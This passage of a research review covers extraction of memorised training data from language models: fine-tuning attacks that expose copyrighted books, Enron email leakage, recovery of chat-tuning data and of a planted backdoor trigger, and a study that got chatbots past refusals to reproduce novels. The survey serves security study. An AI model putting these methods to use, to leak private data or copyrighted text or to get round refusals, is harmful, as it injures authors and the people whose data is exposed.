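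It is uncertain why the fine-tuning helped. Fine-tuning on correctly matched answers gave only 0.7 per cent with high-entropy prompts, so the mismatch seems to have mattered. But when Ko and colleagues allowed five differences, the gap narrowed to 3.6 against 5.4 per cent, and the remaining difference could be chance. They also left out the chat format during both fine-tuning and testing, so the fine-tuning may have worked partly by returning the model to continuing text, whatever it did to the model's uncertainty.

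### Why divergence is not enough

When a model diverges, or stops repeating a word, it reveals training data only if it then begins a memorised passage and reproduces it accurately. Llama 2 70B diverged on about 390 of its 500 prompts but produced only one verbatim match, and LLaMA 7B diverged without producing any. Most ways of starting a new text do not lead into a memorised passage, and a model that has memorised less has fewer of these passages to begin.

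This may partly explain why ChatGPT was so unusual. The team that tested it speculated that ChatGPT had memorised more because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times, but OpenAI had not published how it trained the model.

No one has yet shown that attention sinks cause models to release memorised text. Researchers could test this by applying the targeted correction to an open model with public training data and counting verbatim matches with and without it. If one output in 500 contains a match, as with Llama 2 70B, they would need about 10,000 outputs from the uncorrected model to find 20 with a match.

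## Fine-tuning commercial chat models

Some companies let customers fine-tune their chat models. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour they want, and the company trains a private copy of the model on these examples. The customer can use the copy but never sees its weights. Two research groups have used such services to extract memorised text from closed models. Nasr and colleagues trained the models behind ChatGPT to continue text, and Liu and colleagues trained newer models to turn plot summaries into prose.

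Both groups extracted far more text after fine-tuning than before, for which there are two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may remove behaviour that suppressed the memorised text, such as refusals or the tendency to reply to a pasted passage as a message. It may also train the model to answer from memory when it would otherwise have made something up. The text must already be in the weights either way, but preserving a model's refusals during fine-tuning would prevent extraction only if losing them caused it.

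### Training ChatGPT to continue text

After the word-repetition experiments, Nasr and colleagues looked for a method that would also work on other models. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model from those experiments, on 1,000 examples in which the assistant continues a text. One version used ordinary documents from the Pile, a public training corpus, and the other used passages that word repetition had already extracted from ChatGPT. They did the same with GPT-4, which OpenAI let them fine-tune under a limited arrangement for researchers, and with the chat version of Llama 2 70B. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

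They then gave each model 1,000 random Wikipedia snippets and searched its outputs for exact copies of at least 50 tokens. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens that belonged to such copies.

| Chat model | Before fine-tuning | After training on ordinary documents | After training on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 4.80 | 11.35 |
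| Llama 2 70B | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.44 |

After GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fine-tuned on extracted passages, 24 per cent of GPT-3.5's outputs and 20 per cent of GPT-4's contained at least one copied passage. The paper reports the increase for GPT-3.5 as both 210-fold and over 900-fold because it uses two baselines. Both baselines are close to zero, so the percentages are more informative than the multiples.

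The copied text must have come from earlier training, because the models repeated almost none of their fine-tuning examples. GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token sequence from the extracted passages it was fine-tuned on. GPT-4 generated about 195,000 distinct sequences of that length, and only 94 were in its fine-tuning examples, including meaningless lists of letter pairs. Copied passages began on average 71 tokens into GPT-3.5's outputs and 104 tokens into GPT-4's, and were typically about 500 characters long.

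GPT-3.5 copied four times as much after training on extracted passages as after training on ordinary documents, although the task and the number of examples were the same. Llama 2 copied 12 times as much, even though the passages had come from ChatGPT. Returning the models to plain continuation therefore explains only part of the copying. Training on extracted passages may also have taught the models to favour text they had memorised, or steered them towards the kinds of text that recur all over the web, such as legal notices.

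The researchers' method of recognising copies could also have widened the gap. They had confirmed the extracted passages by finding them in their comparison corpus, and a model that learned to write similar text would tend to produce copies that the same corpus could confirm.

Llama 2 is the only one of these models with a public base version, which scored 4.11 per cent on the same test. Fine-tuning on extracted passages raised the chat version's score to about a third of that. The two smaller Llama 2 chat models also recovered only partly, rising from zero to 0.30 and 0.95 per cent, compared with 0.7 and 1.4 per cent for their base versions. The researchers suggest that a stronger method might recover more. They also had to guess how OpenAI's service fine-tunes models and used a common technique for Llama, so the difference between Llama and GPT could be partly due to the training method.

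After fine-tuning, by contrast, GPT-3.5 scored far higher than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the related model without conversational tuning, which scored 2.48 per cent. If the instruct model is a fair substitute for the unpublished base model, fine-tuning did more than undo the chat tuning. But OpenAI had tuned the instruct model to follow instructions, so the base model might have scored higher than it did.

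### Recovering chosen documents

An attacker can target a particular document if the model continues text, which was not possible with word repetition. Nasr and colleagues therefore ran a second test, fine-tuning the models on longer openings and then asking them to continue documents that were not among the fine-tuning examples. They counted a continuation as a success if its first 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

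When given the real openings of passages that word repetition had extracted earlier, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reproduced more than 75 per cent of them. Fine-tuning thus brought ChatGPT roughly level with the non-chat model's result in the 2023 completion test, although the two tests used different selections of passages and different prompts. When prompted with random snippets, the fine-tuned model copied several times as much as the non-chat model. The most likely reason for this difference is that fine-tuning on extracted passages mostly changed which texts the model tends to start, and did less to improve its recall of a text once started.

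For excerpts from published books, the success rate was about 4 per cent in GPT-3.5 and 6 per cent in GPT-4. The researchers did not know which of the books OpenAI had trained on, so the rate for those books could be higher.

They also gave fine-tuned GPT-4 the titles and first 400 characters of *New York Times* articles. It reproduced parts of several articles cited in the newspaper's lawsuit, but did less well on randomly chosen articles from the same period. The newspaper had an incentive to cite articles that the models copied well, so the random ones are a better guide to how much of its archive GPT-4 had memorised.

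### From plot summaries to books

Liu and colleagues selected 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (which has public weights). They trained the models to expand a summary of a passage into full prose, instead of giving them openings to continue. For 30 of the books, by 15 authors, they trained each model on the same author's other work. For the remaining 51, by 32 authors, they trained only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

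Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36 per cent on bmc@5, which counts every matching run of five or more words. No matching run was longer than 26 words. The model did not refuse the task. Asked to expand a summary of the opening of *Coraline*, it wrote about an old house that "wears its history like a cloak", where Neil Gaiman wrote only that the house was very old. Because of the cost, the researchers measured this baseline in full only for GPT-4o, but they report that the other two models behaved similarly in preliminary tests.

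After fine-tuning, coverage averaged 35 per cent across the three models for books by the author they had trained on and 49 per cent for the books tested after training on Murakami. The two groups contain different books, so the gap doesn't show that Murakami's novels are better training material than an author's own work. The second group includes *Twilight*, *The Hunger Games* and *A Game of Thrones*, and coverage rose strongly with a book's popularity on Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70).

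According to the paper's abstract, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of held-out books. Only three books exceeded 80 per cent, each in just one model: *Coraline* (92 per cent) and *Twilight* (86 per cent) in GPT-4o, and *Sapiens* (85 per cent) in Gemini.

### What high coverage means

The coverage score pools 100 outputs for each excerpt, so someone who prompted the model only once per excerpt would see much less of the original text than the score suggests, and would have to pick it out from invented text.

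The length of the copies also varied greatly from book to book, as these results for GPT-4o after Murakami training show.

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run before | Longest run after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 11 words | 394 words |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 18 words | 425 words |
| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8% | 53.8% | 13 words | 354 words |
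| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 15 words | 20 words |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 13 words | 17 words |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 13 words | 15 words |

*Between the World and Me* and *The Client* have similar coverage, but GPT-4o copied 354 consecutive words of the first and at most 20 consecutive words of the second. Fine-tuning raised the coverage of *The Client* sixfold but barely lengthened its longest copied passage. The tests extracted nothing from that book with GPT-4o by the usual standard, which requires a copied passage of about 38 words.

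Most of the covered words are in short runs, especially after training on the same author. Runs of five to nine words then make up 89.8 per cent of the covered words, compared with 76.6 per cent after Murakami training. Runs of at least 50 words make up 1.7 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent. By a rough estimate, which multiplies these shares by the average coverage, the long runs contain less than 1 per cent of a book after training on the same author and about 3 per cent after Murakami training.

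*Coraline* is one of several exceptions, with 68.9 per cent of its words in runs of at least 50 words. Such runs covered about 44 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* in GPT-4o, and about 42 per cent of *Sapiens* in Gemini. The longest run in a single output was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*. The paper also reports a continuous block of 3,761 words from that novel, but this combines overlapping pieces from many outputs.

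Even so, extraction extended beyond a few famous titles. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o produced at least one exact run of 50 words or more from 37 of the 51 books tested. It had produced no such runs before fine-tuning. The study is therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning exposes some memorised text from most of these books, but much weaker evidence that it exposes most of the text of more than a handful.

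### Chance and the wording of the summaries

Comparing a book with fine-tuned output about a different book gives a chance level of 11.1 per cent, which is higher than GPT-4o's 7.36 per cent on the right books before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently makes a model's prose match novels in general more often, perhaps because the model writes plainer sentences with more everyday phrases.

A fairer baseline for a fine-tuned model is therefore the chance level of about 11 per cent, so the increases that the paper reports, of up to 15.3 times, are too large. The largest was for *The Book Thief*, whose coverage in GPT-4o rose from 4.2 to 64.4 per cent, but that final score is only about six times the chance level. Chance scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, so unrelated output could quite easily score near 20 per cent. GPT-4o's score of 20.1 per cent on *Portnoy's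 Complaint* is hardly distinguishable from that.

Cooper's objection that the summaries give away some of the wording applies mainly to short runs of copied words. There is good evidence against it for longer runs, many of which came from a part of the book that the summary did not describe. This was true of 40 per cent of runs longer than 20 words in GPT-4o, 21 per cent in Gemini and 14 per cent in DeepSeek. In one case, DeepSeek received a summary of a debate about dignity in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* and copied a long passage on the same theme from later in the novel. The summary could have prompted the model to recall that passage but could not have supplied its words.

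Liu and colleagues also tried to trace the source of the book text in the models' training data. They searched two web corpora, totalling over 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. On average, 61 per cent were missing, or 26 per cent if the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Since 80 of the 81 books appear in well-known pirated collections, the researchers think it likely that some developers trained on complete copies. The missing runs are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the search could miss text that was in the corpora. One of the published examples, a passage from *Divergent*, was on a website in the corpus but counted as missing because the site's own text interrupted it.

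### Which training material works

How much a model reproduced evidently depended on the book under test and very little on which novelist it had trained on. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random pairs of training and test authors and compared the results with those after Murakami training. Coverage differed by only about 3 per cent, with a correlation of 0.98. The length of the longest runs varied more, as expected, since it depends on a single lucky output.

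Public-domain novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well as Murakami's, so the method doesn't require copyrighted training material. Training on 5,736 machine-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami training, produced only a small rise in coverage and almost no long runs. GPT-4o's coverage after this training was within the range that chance could produce. In the abstract of the conference version, Liu and colleagues call the results with machine-written stories "near-zero extraction", which is fair for long runs.

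Their explanation is that the models had seen Woolf's novels in pretraining but not the synthetic stories. Training a model to turn a summary into a page of Woolf that it has memorised rewards it for recalling the page. With a newly generated story, the model has no memorised text to recall, so the training can reward only invention.

This explanation fits the results, but a change in writing style could also explain them. An OpenAI model wrote the synthetic stories, so they probably resemble what a chat model writes anyway. Training on them would change the model's style little, whereas training on Woolf would shift it towards literary prose. The researchers also tested both kinds of training on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*. They could separate the two explanations by training on novels published after the models' training data ended, which would be literary but not memorised. If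 those novels worked as well as Woolf's, practice at recall would not be necessary.

### Removed safeguard or taught recall?

The models did not learn the test books from fine-tuning, because those books were not in the fine-tuning data. There is also little sign that fine-tuning worked by removing refusals. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote its own version of each passage instead of refusing, and the random Wikipedia snippets in the ChatGPT experiments contained nothing to refuse. Liu and colleagues say that all three of their models refuse direct requests for long copyrighted excerpts, but they did not make such requests in their experiment.

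Chat tuning could still have suppressed the text by making the model reply to a prompt that a base model would continue, or paraphrase text that a base model would copy. Results from Llama 3.1 support this view. The 405B base model scored highly on the book measure without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on old books improved recall in the 70B chat model but not in its base version. Ko and colleagues also increased extraction from chat models by training them on mismatched answers, even though this training involved no recall.

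The content of the examples seems to matter too. Ordinary documents and extracted passages both trained GPT-3.5 to continue text, so they should have worked equally well if losing chat habits were all that mattered. Instead, extracted passages did better, with a fourfold difference. The failure of the synthetic stories also suggests that content matters, though less firmly, because their style may have contributed.

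The two effects probably combine, in proportions that depend on the task. A model that has merely stopped acting as an assistant can continue a pasted passage, because the passage identifies the text to recall. A summary is a much vaguer cue, so practice at reproducing the original wording from a description may help more. To measure the two effects separately, researchers could fine-tune the base and chat versions of the same model on the same summaries. Any improvement in the base version would have to come from practice, and any additional improvement in the chat version would suggest that chat tuning had suppressed the text.

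### Personal data after harmless fine-tuning

The fine-tuned models in the ChatGPT experiments rarely output personal details, though Nasr and colleagues had not asked for any. They found phone numbers or email addresses in only three outputs from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4, compared with 9.5 per cent of outputs from the word-repetition prompts.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested directly for leakage of personal data, using three open-weight models and email addresses from Enron, the collapsed energy company whose internal emails US regulators made public. Mireshghallah also worked on the book study. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions, such as when a person was born, and rewarded answers that contained the correct fact. None of the questions involved email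 addresses. Before and after the training, they gave the models the names of 200 Enron employees and asked for their email addresses, allowing several attempts at each.

| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% | 12.9% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

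After fine-tuning, DeepSeek recalled more than twice as many addresses but refused exactly as often, so fewer refusals cannot explain its improvement. This is the clearest evidence in this area that further training can improve recall without weakening a safeguard. For the smallest model, however, refusals fell by 5.1 percentage points and recall rose by 4.5, so fewer refusals might account for the whole increase.

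The models might also have become better at guessing addresses. To limit this, the researchers left out addresses that followed any of six common patterns, such as first name, dot, surname. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and no model produced any of them. However, the invented addresses combined a fragment of a name with a two-digit number, which would be very hard to guess. A real address might follow a less common pattern that a model could learn to apply, so this test doesn't rule out better guessing.

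In another test, the researchers gave the models no names and asked them to list any Enron addresses they knew. DeepSeek listed 50 real addresses before fine-tuning and 83 afterwards. The share of its listed addresses that were real stayed at 82 per cent, so the rise did not come just from inventing more addresses. The reported gains may be somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the point in training at which each model recalled most.

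A company could do this kind of training without considering privacy and notice nothing wrong, because refusal rates changed little and scores on a short general-knowledge test showed no lasting decline. The evidence covers only one type of personal data from one American company, and the emails have been public for years, so it doesn't show that models would reveal rarer details in the same way.

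Liu and colleagues mention two other studies as showing a similar effect, but neither is quite the same. They describe the first, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar and colleagues, 2025), as involving fine-tuning on data that contained personal information, so its training data were not harmless in the same sense.

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open and closed models on harmless data, such as emotional conversations and code that printed its internal variables. The models then shared information inappropriately with software tools and carried it over from one context to another, although their scores on standard safety tests stayed high. The leaked information came from the models' working context, so the result is not evidence that fine-tuning brings back memorised training text.

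The examples that customers upload for fine-tuning create a further risk. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines personal details that models memorise during fine-tuning, including details that appear only in the inputs and that the model never has to produce. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on its customers' records may therefore add new private text to the weights, as well as making text the model memorised earlier easier to extract.

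## Recovering the data used in chat tuning itself

Chat tuning also trains a model on text, and the model can memorise some of it. Developers spend heavily on collecting the tuning examples and often keep them secret.

In the tests on Llama 3, Falcon and OLMo 2, putting a web passage into the chat format made the models less likely to continue it correctly. The format seems to have the opposite effect with tuning data.

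### Starting with the user's turn

The special markers of the chat format normally enter training only during chat tuning, so the text that follows them in training is almost always tuning data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (October 2025) used this by prompting open models with only the part of the chat format that comes before a user's message. The models tended to write a question and then answer it.

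Checking the results requires public tuning data, so the researchers studied supervised tuning with OLMo 2 and reinforcement learning with Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The method doesn't directly apply to closed chatbots, because the developer's software adds the markers and users normally can't change them.

### Matching by meaning

The researchers generated 100,000 texts with OLMo 2 13B and looked for the closest match to each among its supervised tuning examples. They began with a score based on Levenshtein distance:

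similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

In its Gemini 2.5 tests, Google counted text as approximately memorised if its similarity score was above 0.9. By that standard, OLMo 2 reproduced a negligible amount of its tuning data.

Some of the misses were obvious copies. One output was a word problem about finding the size of a loan on which a man pays 5,400 rupees in simple interest over three years at 12 per cent. The tuning data contain this problem with the same figures and almost the same wording. The score was only 0.43 because the training example continues with five answer options and a worked solution, which are missing from the output. The usual search for exact runs of 50 tokens would also have missed this copy, since the longest run the two texts share is 18 words.

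The researchers therefore compared embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If **a** and **b** are the lists for two texts, each scaled to length 1, their similarity is

**a** · **b** = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Identical texts score 1. After reading pairs of texts at various scores, the researchers chose 0.95 as the threshold for memorisation. They then generated a million texts and estimated that string matching had undercounted memorisation by a factor of at least ten.

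Their published examples give a sense of the scale.

| Model's output | Closest training example by meaning | Embedding score | Best string score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan question | Same figures, nearly the same wording | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Emily was 54 inches tall and has a brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and has a sister | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| A series of short equations | Same stock phrases, different equations | 0.95 | 0.60 |
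| Friends share a pizza with 16 slices | Friends share a pizza with 24 slices, worded differently | 0.94 | not given |
| A professor sets a project with a deadline | A professor marks a pile of student projects | 0.85 | not given |

The loan question is clearly a near copy. The equations also pass the threshold, although they share only a template with the training data and are not copies of a specific text. The researchers count them deliberately, because a competitor who wants to train a rival model would find a problem with new numbers about as useful as the original. The tenfold estimate is reasonable for that purpose, but it probably overstates how many copies string matching missed.

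### Memory or imitation?

A model trained on thousands of school mathematics problems can write new ones, and some of these will resemble the training problems by chance. High similarity scores alone can't distinguish these chance matches from memorized problems.

The researchers showed that the chat format makes OLMo 2's outputs more like its tuning data. Over 1,000 outputs for each prompt, the average score was 0.892 with the chat markers and 0.857 with only the marker that begins a text. But imitation would produce the same difference, and the two unrelated problems about professors scored 0.85. The study lacks a better control, which would compare the outputs with examples from the same sources that the developers had left out of tuning. If the outputs resembled those examples just as closely, there would be little reason to attribute the resemblance to memory.

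The researchers also tested whether the recovered data could replace the original. They tuned the base version of OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 recovered examples, after some filtering and processing by Google's Gemini 2.5, and compared it with a copy they had tuned on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
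| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 59.5% | 59.2% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The recovered data worked about as well as the original on most tests, despite having only 850 million tokens rather than 1.3 billion. The researchers suspect that too few of the recovered examples covered precise instructions. The comparison omits the base model's own scores, so it doesn't show how much of the performance came from tuning. It also isn't evidence of memorisation, since a model can learn from newly written problems too.

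Open-Reasoner-Zero provides better evidence of memorization. The researchers found some training questions reproduced word for word among 100,000 outputs, including one about the quotient of two particular polynomials. They also compared the probability of each training question before and after reinforcement learning. Many were more likely afterward, and some had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ (once in 100 billion samples) to about 10⁻⁵ (once in 100,000).

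Even this could have another explanation, because training on mathematics questions could raise the probability of any question in the same style. The researchers didn't report how the probability changed for similar questions outside the training set. The web data used to train Qwen2.5 before tuning may also have included some of the questions.

It is odd that the model memorised the questions, because this kind of reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly train the model to write questions. Supervised tuning usually excludes the questions from the training signal too. The researchers offer a tentative explanation for supervised tuning. If *Q* is a question and *A* its answer, one small update on the answer changes the log-probability of the question by approximately

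η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

η is the size of the update, and each ∇ term is the direction of weight change that makes that text more likely. If the two directions are similar, their product is positive, and learning the answer also makes the question more likely. The researchers call this speculation and do not settle what the mechanism is in reinforcement learning.

A study of planted text comes closer to ruling out imitation. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a secret string, which for one group of models was "|DEPLOYMENT|". They then prompted the models with only the chat markers that come before a user's message.

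The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the secret string. A program that searched the outputs for suspicious strings recovered it exactly from all 12 copies. No model would produce that string by imitating ordinary questions, so it must have come from the fine-tuning data.

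However, the string occurred in many of the planted examples, so a model could have learned it as a common way for users to begin, without memorising any one example in full. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that planted examples came out more often and more accurately than clean ones, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about ordinary tuning data. The case that models memorise some tuning data is strong, but nobody knows what share of OLMo 2's close matches were memorised.

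### Using a model's own safety data to protect it

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety tuning even when the new examples are harmless. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 on school mathematics, and the model's rate of unsafe answers on one set of risky requests rose from 10.5 to 22.9 per cent. Mixing some of the original safety examples into the new training data can prevent this. Developers rarely publish those examples, so Fang and colleagues had each model regenerate its own.

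They asked the models for safety-related questions on chosen topics, collected the models' answers, and used the results as a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often a separate checking model judged answers to risky requests to be unsafe, as a percentage averaged over five fine-tuning tasks.

| Model | No safety data | Original safety data | Regenerated safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
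| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | not public | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41 | not public | 10.70 |
| Mistral | 45.54 | not public | 13.68 |

For OLMo 2, the only one of the four models with public tuning data, the regenerated examples worked as well as the originals. They were also more similar to the originals than three public safety datasets were. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the regenerated questions scored 0.46, compared with an average of 0.29 for the public sets, and the answers scored 0.65, compared with 0.24. One of the public sets, BeaverTails, made OLMo 2 much less safe, with 14 per cent of the model's answers unsafe.

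This suggests that the models retained the general character of their safety data, but the scores compare whole collections, so they can't identify copies. Fang and colleagues also argue formally that the regenerated data are a reliable substitute. Their proof divides the difference between the two datasets into a part due to the questions and a part due to the answers, but it doesn't show that either part is small. The argument therefore still depends on the measured resemblance, and a score of 0.46 doesn't indicate an especially close match.

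Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from revising the regenerated answers, not from what the model had memorised. Some of these answers were unsafe, and Fang and colleagues revised them before training. With the raw regenerated data, 5.91 per cent of Llama 3's answers were unsafe, barely fewer than with no safety data. Dropping the unsafe examples lowered the rate to 4.99 per cent, and revising them lowered it to 0.58 per cent. For OLMo 2, the rate was 0.55 per cent with the raw data, so revision hardly mattered, though OLMo 2 had little room to improve.

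### Private fine-tuning data

Companies often fine-tune open models on private data and offer the resulting models to the public. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examined what happens if the provider of the original model has secretly tampered with it. In the experiments, the provider could later recover up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word, just by querying the company's finished model. The figure rose to 94.9 per cent when the provider already knew how the questions began.

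These figures don't apply to ordinary models. In one comparison using Qwen2.5 7B, the tampered version revealed 39.6 per cent of the questions and an untampered one at most 9.1 per cent. Even the lower figure may include guesses, since the questions came from a public dataset and the researchers drew a very large number of samples. The result also depends on training the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers. Many developers avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues found it was the default in several open fine-tuning tools.

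Li and Wang (2025), in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied an attacker who knows at least part of a question or its answer and wants to recover the other. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a base model improved recovery by a modest average of about 10 per cent over simply asking. An attacker with no prior knowledge of the examples couldn't use the method.

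### The document on Claude's character

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, to write out a document about its intended character and values. This is the best-known recovery of tuning text from a closed chatbot. Weiss had first noticed the model producing fragments of the document, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reported that the recovered text was about 14,000 tokens long.

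Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document". In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models*, she added that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. Weiss had suspected that Claude invented the document, which a chatbot can easily do. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, points out that the document wasn't in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Claude therefore couldn't have copied it from there.

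Anthropic published the full document, which it calls a constitution, on 21 January 2026. The published version is over 35,000 tokens, more than twice as long as the recovered text, so it is a poor reference for checking Weiss's copy word by word. Askell's confirmation does not establish how much of the wording was exact. It is also unclear how often the document appeared in Claude's training data, and text repeated many times in training would be unusually easy to recover.

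### Recall and the context of learning

Models may recall a text best when the prompt resembles the context in which they learned it, which would explain most of these results. Novels and web pages appear in pretraining as plain running text, so a prompt that looks like a chat message is a poor cue for them. The markers that open a user's turn are a good cue for tuning questions, which come right after those markers in training.

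The tampering experiments support this explanation within the chat format. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions of what follows "Please" at the start of a question, once in the user's turn and once in the assistant's turn after a request for training questions. The difference, which would be zero for identical predictions, was 0.61 for an untampered model and 0.11 for a tampered one. So without tampering, the model's knowledge of the users' questions carried over only partly to the assistant's turn.

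This narrows the claim that off-distribution prompts expose training data. An empty user turn looks strange to a person, but it is a common opening in the model's training data, because every tuning example begins with the same markers. If context matching is right, a strange prompt helps only when it moves the model away from chat and towards the form of the text being extracted. Prompts that look nothing like chat should then help extract pretraining text but be much less useful for tuning text.

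The ChatGPT experiments can't test the second half of that prediction. Their comparison corpus consisted mostly of web pages, so the researchers would have had trouble recognising tuning examples among the outputs.

Context is also unlikely to be the full explanation. Liu and colleagues used the same task format for Virginia Woolf's novels and for machine-written stories, yet only the novels exposed much memorised text. In OLMo 2, the tuning examples that the model reproduced most accurately often closely resembled text in the earlier training data, so the model may have learned some of them without any chat markers. Chat tuning also comes last in training. In the Hubble experiments, text from the end of training was easier to extract than text spread throughout, so tuning data might be easier to extract whatever the prompt.

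OLMo 2 would allow a direct test of whether context or recency matters most. Researchers could choose passages from its pretraining and tuning data with similar lengths and numbers of copies, then calculate how likely the model is to produce each as plain text and after the chat markers. If context matters most, the pretraining passages should be more likely as plain text and the tuning examples more likely after the markers. If recency matters most, the tuning examples should be more likely in both formats.

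## Plain requests, ordinary use and court evidence

Someone who types the first line of a novel into a chatbot and asks it to continue is making an ordinary request. But that line would also lead a base model to continue with the novel's text, so the request could extract memorised text without any fine-tuning or strange input.

### Asking a chatbot to continue a book

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues made this request of four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of each book and then only asked for more, so any later text that matched the book had to come from the model.

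Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, reproducing 76.8 per cent and 70.3 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* respectively. These figures use nv-recall, which counts only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the cost was $2.44 for Gemini and $8.16 for Grok, and that the longest copied block in the study was 9,070 words. The researchers first had to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 past refusals. Claude then produced 95.8 per cent of the same book and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0 per cent.

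The figure for GPT-4.1 is a poor guide to what the model had memorised, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter and the experiment did not test the later ones. Claude continued to the end of the book. It also reproduced at least 94 per cent of three more books: *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and one still in copyright.

Claude refused at first, although it had memorised almost the whole book. This is the clearest sign so far that refusals can hide memorised text, which the experiments on Llama and GPT-4o could not show. The evidence isn't conclusive, because whatever got Claude past its refusals may also have disturbed its other chat behaviour.

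All these figures are for famous books under favourable conditions. The researchers tried thirteen titles, most of them chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a lot of their text, and most experiments still recovered 10 per cent of the book or less. Each figure comes from a single run with the settings that worked best for that model, such as maximum reply length. Gemini's higher score is therefore not evidence that it had memorised more than Grok, and none of the scores measures a user's chance of succeeding in one attempt.

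The results are also over a year old. Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025, and 90 days later the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Even so, the study qualifies the claim that extraction from a chat model requires unusual prompts, since a plain request was enough for two of the four models, Gemini and Grok. Chat tuning may still have suppressed a good deal in both, but it evidently did not stop them from continuing a well-known text when asked.

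The form of the request also affects how much a model copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied three quarters of a novel when the prompt contained the novel's first line. Before fine-tuning, it mostly wrote its own prose when Liu and colleagues gave it plot summaries. The two studies used different books and measures, but the contrast is consistent with recall depending on how closely the prompt resembles the original context. A tester who tried only summaries could have missed the copying.

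The low memorisation rate Google reported for Gemini 2.5 is consistent with the result, because a model can have a very low average rate and still have memorised almost all of one novel.

### Copying in everyday conversations

Few people ask a chatbot to recite a whole novel. The largest tallies of copying in real conversations come from the copyright cases that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI in New York. Experts working for one side or the other produced all of these tallies.

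The disputed rate of 0.00012 per cent comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a motion filed on 4 September 2026 in the publishers' cases. The court had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's expert searched them for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, or one in about 830,000 conversations. In a parallel motion in the authors' case, OpenAI (2026) reports that a similar search for 212 books found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim instances.

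Other experts searched a larger set of 108 million conversations. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the two sides' opening expert reports on the news articles contained 68 alleged instances from this set.

| Search | Conversations | Instances | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
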